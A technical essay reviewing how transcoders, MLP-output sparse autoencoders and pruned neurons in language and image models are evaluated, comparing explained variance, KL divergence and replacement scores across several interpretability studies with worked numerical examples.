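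Suppose a layer with a skip lies between two latents. The earlier latent then contributes to the later one through the skip as well as directly. The skip contribution is the earlier latent's activation times e·(W_skip d), where d is its decoder direction and e is the later latent's encoder direction. If the activation is 4 and the product e·(W_skip d) is 0.1, the skip adds 0.4. The 0.1 depends only on the weights, as does the corresponding factor e·d in a direct connection. Norms and attention complicate both paths equally. With ten such layers in between, there are 1,024 routes, because each skip can be used or bypassed, but multiplying the ten matrices I + W_skip together sums over all of them.

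With a skip connection, researchers can still calculate how strongly one latent affects another, but part of that effect is a number from a dense matrix, with no named intermediate steps.

W_skip may not capture the MLP's real linear behaviour. In the |x| example, it has a slope of −1 that the function doesn't have on average, and the latent corrects it. A regression can also reflect correlations in the data. If an MLP computes x₁² and another coordinate x₂ rises and falls with x₁² in ordinary text, the best linear fit may use x₂, which the MLP doesn't use. A circuit drawn through x₂ would then be wrong, even though the fit would be accurate on that text.

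### Adding the identity

Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder". Its output becomes x + ŷ, and its target becomes x + y, the residual stream after the block.

The error is the same before and after the conversion, because (x + ŷ) − (x + y) = ŷ − y. The denominator of FVU, the variance of the target, is what changes. With the running example's squared error of 0.8, an MLP output of variance 4 and a stream of variance 100:

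| | Target y | Target x + y |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance of the target | 4 | 100 |
| FVU | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| Stream after splicing | x + ŷ | x + ŷ |

Delta loss is also unchanged, because later layers receive the same vector. Explained variance rises from 80% to 99.2%, although the prediction is no better. Even a network that always predicted the average of y would explain 96% of the stream's variance, because its error would be 4 out of 100.

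The converted score also can't be compared with a residual-stream SAE's score, because the SAE has to reconstruct all of x + y from a few latents, while the converted transcoder receives x exactly and has to predict only y. Claims that whole transformer blocks are almost perfectly linear also need to be checked for the skip connection's contribution. Salfati cites earlier linearity scores above 0.99 but subtracts the block's input before fitting, which removes the part that the identity matrix alone would explain.

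## When do explained variance and downstream loss disagree about transcoders?

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues' plain transcoders explained less variance than the SAEs and also raised the loss more, so the two measures agreed. The clearest disagreement comes from comparing transcoders with the MLP's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and corrected their output with a trained linear map. The corrected neurons predicted the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but models built from them stayed closer to the original model's predictions.

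### Pruned neurons as a rival

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in the study have gated MLPs, whose neurons can take large positive or negative values. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron's positive and negative values as separate units. On each token, they keep the k strongest units (k = 32, 64 or 128) and set the rest to zero. The pruned output, yₖ, is a sum of k fixed directions, like a transcoder's output, but its activations come from the MLP's own gated function, which a transcoder latent can only approximate.

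They replaced every MLP layer in this way, measured KL on the whole replacement model, and compared the results with open transcoders across a range of L0. They tested four versions:

| Correction | Output | FVU | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yₖ | Highest of the four; above 1 on Gemma 3 4B | High |
| Linear map | Wyₖ + b | Above the transcoders | Below the transcoders |
| Linear map and skip | Wyₖ + W_skip·x + b | Lower | No further gain |
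| Linear map, skip and rank-1 terms | As above, plus a learned rank-1 term for each active neuron | Equal or slightly lower | No further gain |

Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the normalization layer after Gemma's MLP pushes the uncorrected FVU above 1. This layer stretches the pruned output to roughly the length of a full one, even if its direction is poor. If the pruned and true outputs have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.4, the squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2 times the squared length of the true output. A prediction in the same direction as the pruned output but only 40% as long would reduce this to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 times.

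The matrix W starts as the identity, so training begins from the uncorrected neurons. W changes each neuron's output direction without adding active units, and b can restore the average contribution of the pruned neurons. The rank-1 terms have separate learned vectors for a neuron's positive and negative activations.

The paper gives two accounts of how much of the FVU gap the skip closes. In the main text, which focuses on Gemma 3 4B, the skip closes only part of it. In the appendix, which summarises all the models, the transcoders' FVU falls between those of the linear map alone and the linear map with a skip. If the appendix is right, neurons with a skip beat the transcoders on both measures, and FVU and KL disagree only about neurons without a skip.

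### Does the extra variance matter to the model?

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour, because transcoders explain more variance than neurons with a linear map but have a higher KL divergence, and because adding a skip connection to the neurons increases the explained variance without lowering KL.

The second reason is better evidence because the versions with and without a skip connection had the same training objective. It shows that a substitute can explain more variance without improving the model's predictions. However, the variance the skip connection explains may not be the same variance that transcoders explain and neurons miss.

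The first reason is that the corrections and the transcoders were trained differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained all three corrections on the sum of the FVU in each layer and the KL divergence from the original model. Training ran for 10,000 steps on web text, or about 164 million tokens if each step accumulated four batches of 32 texts. They evaluated the transcoders on the same kind of text but did not train them further.

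Most of the transcoders seem to have been trained on squared error alone. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma 3 transcoders on squared error with a sparsity penalty, and finetuned only "a select few" of their networks on KL. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) says that what appear to be the same Qwen 3 transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs, which suggests squared error but doesn't establish the exact loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't include a transcoder with a KL-trained correction, so their comparison doesn't control for the training objective.

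A small example shows why this matters. Suppose y has two independent coordinates with variances 1 and 3, and the model's predictions are a hundred times more sensitive to the first, with curvatures of 0.2 and 0.002. A substitute has room to reproduce only one of them and outputs the mean of the other:

| Trained on | Coordinate kept | FVU | Approximate KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Second | 1/4 = 0.25 | ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 |
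| KL | First | 3/4 = 0.75 | ½ × 0.002 × 3 = 0.003 |

The two substitutes have the same architecture and capacity, but each scores better on the measure it was trained on. If one used neurons and the other used transcoder latents, the result would look like evidence about neurons and latents, even though it came entirely from the loss function.

In the example, the network trained on squared error uses its capacity to fit variance that barely affects the predictions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion can be true even if their comparison is unfair. But an unfair comparison can't establish that neurons are a better replacement than equally trained transcoders.

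### Training SAEs on KL

The effect of the training objective is easiest to see when researchers change it and keep the architecture fixed. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small with three objectives. The ordinary SAEs minimised squared error. The end-to-end SAEs minimised the KL divergence between the intact and spliced models' predictions, with no loss term for reconstructing the activation itself. The third kind minimised the KL divergence plus the squared error in the activations of later layers. All three objectives included an L1 penalty, and the language model's weights stayed frozen.

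At similar sparsity, the SAEs raised the loss by these amounts, in nats, with L0 in brackets:

| Before layer | Squared error | KL | KL and later-layer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

Training on KL alone cut the damage by 57% at the first two layers and 35% at the third. Poor tuning of the ordinary SAEs is unlikely to explain this, because Braun and colleagues made most design choices to suit those SAEs and reused the same choices for the others. Doubling the ordinary SAEs' training data or enlarging their dictionaries made no noticeable difference.

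The end-to-end SAE reconstructed activations much less accurately than an ordinary SAE chosen to have similar loss. Before layer 10, its output was on average 15% as long as the true activation, compared with 91% for the ordinary SAE. Even with a perfect direction, an output that short would have a squared error of 0.85² = 72% of the activation's squared length, and the end-to-end SAE's directions were also worse. The short output has little effect on the model's predictions because later layers normalise the residual stream before reading it, which largely undoes a change in length.

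I expect a transcoder trained on KL to lose less accuracy this way. A block adds the transcoder's output to x, which the splice leaves intact, so an output at 15% of its proper length would barely affect the sum.

Braun and colleagues also found an example of variance that the model hardly uses. Before layer 10, the direction with the most variance is almost exactly the direction of the very large activations at the first token. When they replaced the component in this direction at later tokens with one from another text, the predictions changed by a KL of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions. The ordinary SAE still reproduced the component faithfully. It had 593 latents in a cluster that pointed partly away from this direction, compared with two in the SAE trained on KL and later-layer error. Squared error can therefore lead a network to devote many latents to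 something with little effect on the output, as Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect of transcoders, although this evidence comes from SAEs on the residual stream.

One objection to training on KL is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. I find this persuasive as a reason to train on KL, but it doesn't make KL a neutral test afterwards. In their results, the SAEs trained on KL alone left much larger errors in the activations of every later layer than ordinary SAEs did, so the spliced model may have reached similar predictions by a different route. Adding the later-layer error to the objective brought those errors close to the ordinary SAE's while keeping most of the improvement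 in loss.

### A short finetune

End-to-end training is slow because every step runs the language model twice, once intact and once with the SAE spliced in, and then sends gradients back through it. Braun and colleagues' runs took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary ones. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) instead trained SAEs on squared error and switched to a mixture of squared error and KL for the last 25 million tokens. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this removed 20% to 50% of the increase in loss caused by splicing in the SAE. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data, except in the sparsest setting, with 20 active latents.

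Karvonen also finetuned an SAE on KL alone. Its validation loss was almost the same as with the mixture of KL and squared error, but its squared error on the training data was significantly worse. This difference barely shows in the downstream loss, so it makes sense to keep squared error in the objective.

McDougall and colleagues used a version of this mixture for the few Gemma Scope 2 networks they finetuned:

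L = (MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

The factor α is needed to put the two terms on the same scale, because the ratio of squared error to KL varied from about 50 to 1,000 across Karvonen's settings. The researcher chooses β, the weight on KL relative to squared error. Setting β = 1 gives Karvonen's objective, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

If one substitutes α into L, the KL cancels and L always equals the MSE, which makes it look as though KL has no influence. But training treats α as a constant when it computes the gradient, which gives

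∇L = MSE · (∇log MSE + β·∇log KL) / (1 + β)

so the objective trades off percentage changes. With β = 1, a 10% fall in KL is worth about as much as a 10% fall in squared error. Suppose the squared error is 0.8 and KL is 0.008, so α is 100. An update that raises the squared error by 0.04 (5%) and lowers KL by 0.0008 (10%) changes the objective by (0.04 − 100 × 0.0008) / 2 = −0.02. Training would accept this update, although it makes FVU worse.

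McDougall and colleagues don't report how the finetuning changed delta loss or FVU. Comparisons between transcoders and MLP-output SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 should therefore include finetuned networks on both sides or on neither.

### How much of the neurons' lead could come from training?

Karvonen's other experiments suggest that a simple correction can capture much of the benefit. Adding a low-rank linear map after a trained SAE, and training the map to improve the model's predictions, gave about 60% of the gain from finetuning the whole SAE. A rank-2 change to the SAE's own weights gave more than half. Adding a linear map to full finetuning gave little further gain, so Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

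Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the neurons this kind of correction, at full rank and with its KL term scaled by Karvonen's method, but did not correct the transcoders. On Gemma 3 4B, uncorrected neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, as Anthropic researchers had found before. (The appendix reports a higher KL for the transcoders than for "any neuron variant", which presumably means the corrected ones.) So the neurons' lead appears only after training that includes KL.

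The size of Karvonen's gains can't be carried over directly, because Karvonen spliced in one SAE at a time. If Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the KL term in training from the full replacement model, as their description suggests, each correction could also learn to compensate for errors from earlier layers. Transcoders trained one layer at a time on the intact model's activations are not exposed to those errors during training.

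Two more runs would settle most of this. The first would fit W and b to the neurons by ordinary least squares, with no KL term. If the neurons still had a lower KL than the transcoders, training on KL couldn't be the reason. The second would put the same linear map after each transcoder and train it on the same objective for the same number of tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the second kind of control in a different comparison. Its own method trains on the model's output distribution, so it retrains the competing transcoders on KL too.

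The training objective can also make the two measures disagree among transcoders. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoder-based layers to reproduce the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without the "bridging loss" term in training, the normalized error in the hidden states stayed low, but KL rose substantially when adapter layers replaced only some of the model's layers.

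### Reversals without training on KL

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained their own transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, and their description of that training includes no KL term. They report FVU and KL on a million tokens for these and two Gemma Scope 2 transcoders:

| Transcoder | L0 | FVU | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| TopK, encoder started at neuron directions | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
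| TopK, each latent tied to one neuron | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 |
| TopK, latents pulled towards combinations of a few neurons | 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 |
| Gemma Scope 2, small L0 | 47 | 0.156 | 4.59 |
| Gemma Scope 2, large L0 | 154 | 0.106 | 1.23 |

Among the four transcoders with L0 = 32, starting the encoder at neuron directions raises FVU by 7% but lowers KL by 10%, and tying each latent to a neuron raises FVU by 13% but lowers KL by 11%. These reversals support the idea that neuron directions preserve something that FVU underweights, and training on KL can't explain them. But pulling latents towards combinations of neurons made both measures worse, so closeness to neurons doesn't reliably help.

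The differences are modest, and the table has no error bars. The table is labelled as layer 22, but the KLs look too large for a single layer. For tokens sampled from the original model's predictions, a KL of 4.59 means that the spliced model assigns about a hundredth of the original probability, in geometric mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained five transcoders on every layer of this model, which matches the five TopK rows, so the KLs probably come from replacing all the MLPs. If the FVUs cover only layer 22, a reversal could be due to the other layers.

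The Gemma Scope 2 FVUs are for a different target, the MLP's output after the norm, so only the KLs in those rows are comparable with the others. The plain TopK transcoder with 32 active latents has a KL 72% below that of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder with 47. Some of this gap could be because the TopK transcoders were tested on the same kind of text they were trained on. Still, with a gap that large between two transcoders, beating an open transcoder on KL is weak evidence of beating transcoders in general.

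### Do transcoders have lower KL than SAEs at the same FVU?

In a footnote, Shabalin and Piotrowski write that earlier researchers preferred transcoders to MLP-output SAEs partly because transcoders "achieve lower KL at similar FVU". If so, the two make errors of similar size, but the SAE's errors lie in directions that affect later layers more. FVU would then understate the transcoder's advantage.

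The footnote gives no data or citation for its claim. The splicing studies described earlier don't establish it either, because they compared losses at equal L0, where a lower loss could come from a lower FVU. Testing the claim would require pairs with matching FVU.

Shabalin and Piotrowski had suitable networks for such a test. They trained two MLP-output SAEs at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with 262,144 latents and k = 64, the same layer, size and sparsity as some of their transcoders. They report how many of the SAEs' latents match neurons, but not the SAEs' FVU or KL. They also suggest that MLP-output SAEs may be the more promising basis for tracing circuits.

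The Gemma Scope 2 pairs would allow a broader test. For each layer and dictionary size, one could plot KL against FVU for the SAEs and transcoders at the three sparsity levels, then compare the curves where their FVUs overlap. If the transcoders' curve were consistently lower, the footnote would be right for those models. The comparison should start with transcoders that have no skip connection, since a skip connection could change the directions of the errors as well as their size.

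## What happens when every MLP layer is replaced at once?

Most of the splicing tests described so far replace only one MLP. Circuit analysis needs more replacements, because a path from the prompt to the prediction crosses many layers and researchers want readable latents at all of them. In a full replacement model, every transcoder after the first reads a residual stream that earlier transcoders have changed, and a one-layer score doesn't show how it will behave on that input.

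### Why one-layer scores do not add up

Suppose the substitutes at two layers shift the model's final vector by a and b along the same direction, and the loss has curvature h in that direction. By the second-order expansion used earlier, the two together do damage of

½h(a + b)² = ½ha² + ½hb² + hab

The first two terms are the degradation each substitute causes alone. The third depends on how the two substitutes' errors are related. If each causes 0.02 nats of degradation alone, the pair causes 0.04 when the errors are unrelated, 0.08 when they are identical and none when they are opposite.

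Small increases in loss at each layer produce a large total in a deep model, even if they only add. If replacing each MLP alone raises the loss by 0.03 nats, replacing all 34 in Gemma 3 4B would raise it by about 1 nat, which would cut the geometric mean probability of the correct token to 36% of its original value.

The errors also change under full replacement. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output y from its input x in the intact model, but it now receives x + e, where e is the error that has built up in earlier layers. Ordinary transcoder training doesn't teach the transcoder to respond to e as the MLP would.

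### Three protocols

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* defines three ways to run the test:

- **Single-layer:** one MLP is replaced, and all the others are the originals.
- **Clean-input:** substitutes stand in for all the MLPs, but each one reads the residual stream from a run of the intact model.
- **Error-propagating:** substitutes stand in for all the MLPs, and each one reads the stream as earlier substitutes have left it.

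Only the error-propagating protocol produces a model that runs on its own. The clean-input protocol needs the original model to supply the inputs to each replacement layer. Errors still accumulate in the residual stream under the clean-input protocol, but they don't affect those inputs.

The experiments used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The transcoders used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token, with averages of 8, 16 and 32. All of them trained on the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions. There was a separate set of per-layer transcoders for each protocol, and cross-layer transcoders for the two protocols that replace every MLP. The researchers then tested each set under all three protocols. For per-layer transcoders, the loss rose by these amounts:

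| Trained with | Tested with | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | Single-layer, averaged over layers | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Single-layer | All four layers replaced | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6 to 2.2 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. For scale, the model's loss during pretraining was still 0.13 nats above its final value after 27% of the compute, and 0.31 nats above it after 8%. So even the best set of single-layer transcoders, with all four in place, raises the loss to its level at an early stage of training.

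For these single-layer transcoders, most of the damage from replacing all four MLP layers at once is the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. That sum, four times the one-layer average, is 0.52 to 0.76 nats, and the measured range is 0.56 to 0.99. If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same transcoders, compounding adds between 8% and 30% to the sum. The excess could be much larger in a deeper model, where errors can compound over more layers.

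### What a gap between protocols reveals

Clean-input training reduced the degradation from replacing all four MLPs to 0.18 nats, about the same as from replacing one MLP with a single-layer transcoder. Four transcoders that each copied their own MLP as well as the single-layer ones did should produce a degradation of around 0.5 nats or more. The paper attributes such results to compensation. When the only objective is the final prediction, no transcoder has to match its own MLP, and a later one can learn to cancel the errors of an earlier one. This is possible even with clean inputs, because the earlier error also depends on the clean stream, and a later transcoder can partly infer it from its own input.

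Inputs unlike the training data can't by themselves explain why the clean-input set raised the loss by 2.9 nats or more under error propagation. The single-layer transcoders also trained only on clean inputs, yet inserting all four raised the loss by at most 0.99 nats, about a third as much. A set of transcoders that relies on cancellation fails when other errors replace the ones it learned to cancel.

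The paper's own method splits the model's weight matrices into many rank-1 pieces and keeps only the pieces that each token needs. It raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols. The best clean-input transcoders, with 16 active latents, raised it by only 0.23 nats in their own protocol. The paper describes the difference as a tradeoff for using a decomposition that doesn't compensate. However, the method is stable partly because its training switches off random subsets of pieces in random subsets of matrices, which creates situations like those in both whole-model protocols. Transcoders trained on a random mixture of protocols might also become more stable.

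These gaps apply to transcoders trained together on KL. Most public per-layer transcoders were trained one layer at a time, so they could not learn to cancel each other's errors and should behave more like the single-layer set. Shabalin and Piotrowski's corrected neurons may have been able to learn this, and a clean-input run would help show how much of their low KL comes from cancelling errors.

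### With SAEs, the MLPs still run

An MLP-output SAE leaves the original MLP running, whereas a transcoder replaces it. When every layer is substituted at once, the original MLPs under SAEs still respond to the residual stream as altered by earlier substitutions, but transcoders have to compute that response themselves.

The difference is easiest to see for a small error e that reaches a layer. Let J be the Jacobian of the MLP, J_T that of the transcoder and J_S that of the SAE, and let r be the error that the substitute makes on a clean input. Leaving attention aside, the error in the stream after the block is approximately:

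| At this layer | Error after the block |
|---|---|
| Original MLP | e + Je |
| MLP-output SAE | e + J_S·Je + r |
| Transcoder, error-propagating | e + J_T·e + r |
| Transcoder, clean-input | e + r |

In a single-layer test, e is zero at the replaced layer, so J_T does not affect the score. Two substitutes with the same r therefore get the same score, even if they would respond very differently to an altered residual stream.

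Suppose every MLP in a four-layer model removes half of any error along a certain direction, so that J = −0.5 there, and each substitute adds an error of 1 in that direction. The SAEs preserve the MLPs' corrections perfectly, while the transcoders' outputs don't change in response to the error. After each layer in turn, the error is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88 with SAEs, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 with transcoders. If the damage grows with the square of the error, the transcoders do about 4.6 times as much, even though the two methods score the same when only one layer is replaced. Transcoders do better if the MLPs instead amplify the error by half at each layer, because the final error is then 8.1 with SAEs and still 4 with transcoders.

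In practice, transcoders don't respond to small input changes the way MLPs do. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the two and found low similarity. An SAE doesn't pass on the MLP's response perfectly either, because only its active latents can transmit it.

Delta loss under full replacement therefore measures different things for the two methods. With SAEs, the MLPs still do all the computation, and delta loss shows how well their outputs survive compression into a few latents at every layer. With transcoders, it shows how well sparse networks can replace the MLPs. Equal delta loss is thus again a stronger result for the transcoders, provided that it isn't due to compensation.

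Testing both SAEs and transcoders with clean inputs and again with error propagation would separate the two effects. With clean inputs, an SAE reconstructs the intact model's y and a transcoder predicts it from the intact model's x, so each adds only its own error r. Any further difference under error propagation would come from how they respond to an altered residual stream. The three studies that used loss to compare transcoders with MLP-output SAEs replaced only one layer at a time, so their results don't show which is better in a full replacement model.

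### Anthropic's replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made the full replacement model a central tool of circuit analysis. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The prediction for the MLP output at layer l adds up contributions from the latents at that layer and all earlier ones:

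ŷₗ = Σ_{m≤l} D_{m→l}·zₘ

Here zₘ holds the latents that read the stream at layer m, and D_{m→l} holds the directions they write at layer l. The training loss is the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The training inputs come from the intact model.

For the 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized error of about 11.5% averaged over layers. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%. These errors were measured on clean inputs, but in the replacement model, errors from earlier layers carry into the inputs of later ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tested this mismatch, although these transcoders had to match each MLP's output and not just the final prediction.

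For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The prompts included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easily predicted tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues also trained a per-layer transcoder at every layer. At the same total number of latents, cross-layer transcoders had lower error and matched the original model more often. That comparison favours cross-layer transcoders, which have more parameters because each latent needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. With equal training compute, they were better on some metrics and about equal on others. In a joint replication by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained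 both kinds on GPT-2 with roughly equal parameter counts. The cross-layer transcoders again generally did better on the replacement score, a measure calculated from circuit graphs.

### Error nodes

A replacement model whose predictions differ from the original's on half the prompts can't be used to explain what the original did on those prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add each MLP's reconstruction error, y − ŷ, as a constant, and fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original model's run. This local model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoders are.

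In a circuit graph, each of these constants becomes an error node. It affects later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so researchers can't trace a path past it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the graph can't show where the latents behind the refusal get their input.

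The local replacement model also allows a direct test of how transcoders respond to an altered stream. Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention patterns in this model and the original, changed the activity at the same point in both, and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew over further layers, more in size than in direction. Per-layer transcoders had lower squared error after one layer, but after several layers the largest ones accumulated error slightly faster. In the table's terms, the difference between J and J_T is large enough to matter within a single layer.

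### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, take the absolute value of every connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections, and one node's influence on another is the total strength of all paths between them. If the matrix A holds the rescaled connections, the matrix of influences is

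B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Every path to the output starts at either a prompt token or an error node. The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that comes from paths starting at prompt tokens. The **completeness score** is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from latents or tokens and 20% from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.80 at any depth. But the replacement score counts only paths that avoid error nodes at every step, so for paths of n steps it is 0.8ⁿ, or 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four.

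Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one prompt, with 10 million latents of each kind:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so at a typical node the per-layer transcoders account for nearly as much of the input as the cross-layer transcoder does. Their lower replacement score seems to come from longer paths. On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If these lengths held for the first prompt, the simple chain would predict replacement scores of 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual figures.

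Paths are shorter because a cross-layer latent can do in one step what per-layer transcoders do in several. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path through latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into latents at layer 1. If the original model does go through those steps, as it may, the cross-layer transcoder scores higher because it leaves them out.

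The replacement score describes the local replacement model, in which error terms restore every layer's output and no error reaches the next transcoder. It therefore doesn't test a full replacement model, despite its name. Shabalin and Piotrowski accordingly group it with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, and use "replacement" only for KL divergence and top-token agreement.

### When the replacement score and KL disagree

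Shabalin and Piotrowski computed replacement scores on 30 prompts for transcoders and for the MLPs' own most active neurons. With 10 to 100 active units per token (L0), the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. With every neuron active, the score is 1.0 by definition because nothing is missing, so the advantage a transcoder can offer is a higher score than the neurons at a low L0.

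The ranking is different on KL, where the corrected neurons did better than the transcoders, and a TopK transcoder did far better than a less sparse Gemma Scope 2 one. If the same transcoders appear in both tests, the Gemma Scope ones do better on the replacement score but worse on KL. They may explain more of each MLP's output on clean inputs but be less robust to the errors that build up in a full replacement model.

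Lindsey and colleagues saw the two measures move apart in a single set of skip transcoders on GPT-2. They finetuned all the transcoders together on a mixture of squared error and the KL of the full replacement model:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL of the full replacement model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Average FVU | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

KL fell by 39%, while the other two measures became slightly worse. Compensation would produce this pattern, because transcoders can learn to cancel one another's errors, which lowers KL without making any single error smaller. The finetuning could also have moved the errors into directions that affect the final prediction less. Testing the finetuned transcoders one layer at a time would help distinguish these explanations, since a transcoder can't benefit from cancellation when every other layer uses its original MLP.

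Skip connections had a similar effect. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones at equal L0, but they generally didn't get better replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip path carries errors from earlier layers forward. Anything the skip predicts correctly improves FVU, even if it is predicted from those errors, but only the part that traces back to latents and tokens improves the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip still helped somewhat overall. So the skip transcoder's lead over SAEs in one-layer tests may shrink when every layer has a skip.

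### An image generator with 32 transcoders

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced many MLPs with transcoders in an image model, FLUX.1 schnell. This transformer turns noise into an image in four denoising steps, guided by a text prompt. Its first 19 blocks process text and image tokens with separate MLPs. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each of the two MLPs in 16 of these blocks. The other three blocks and the 38 that follow kept their original weights.

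Individually, the image transcoders left between 4% and 30% of the variance unexplained, and the text transcoders between 0.1% and 1.1%. Mazur and colleagues then put all 32 into the model at once, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. They compared these images with the original model's in compressed form, before they were decoded into pixels. The mean cosine similarity was 0.784 and the mean squared error was 0.479. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.784 implies a squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.784) = 43% of the squared length. The images kept the overall composition, object placement and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

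Errors have more chances to grow in an image generator than in a single pass through a language model, because each denoising step takes the previous step's output as its input. Mazur and colleagues measured this incidentally while checking their local replacement model, which restores the error terms and differs from the original only through rounding. Using it only at the last of the four steps gave a mean squared error of 0.00008, while using it only at the first gave 0.025, about 300 times as much. Some of the 0.479 therefore probably reflects the generator's sensitivity to small changes, and judging how much the transcoders preserve would require a comparison with ablated MLPs.

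Error nodes also remain important in the circuit graphs. For latents in the image stream, other latents account for 46% of the input that the graph tries to explain, and error nodes account for 30%. The error nodes' share includes latents that the tracing procedure didn't follow further. For latents in the text stream, where the transcoders are more accurate, other latents account for 84%.

The study also compared transcoders with MLP-output SAEs of the same architecture, at three blocks and in both streams. The transcoders had equal or slightly lower normalized error at the same L0 in all six cases. But this comparison tested one MLP at a time on clean inputs, and the full-replacement test included only transcoders. In a generator with 32 SAEs, the original MLPs would still respond to the accumulated errors, but the study did not test whether its images would stay closer to the originals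 than with transcoders.

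## Does a high fidelity score show that a transcoder computes what the MLP computes?

No, because FVU, delta loss and KL all compare outputs on a sample of text, and two functions can produce the same output for every input in the sample but compute it differently.

Suppose an MLP copies two inputs separately, with y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂), and that in ordinary text x₁ and x₂ are always both 1 or both 0. A transcoder can predict both outputs with a single latent:

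z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), ŷ = (z, z)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Occurs in the text | MLP output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | Yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | No | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

On this text the transcoder's FVU is 0, and splicing it in changes no prediction. It is also sparser than a faithful copy, which would need two active latents on (1, 1). But removing x₁ eliminates only y₁ in the MLP, while it eliminates both outputs in the transcoder. Such interventions are a standard way to test a circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues also want connections between latents that hold for every input, which agreement on typical text can't guarantee.

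Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed that ordinary training can produce this kind of mismatch. Olah's model outputs the absolute value of each input coordinate, which takes two ReLU neurons per coordinate. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly those neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detects this input as a whole and produces all three outputs, although the model processes the input like any other.

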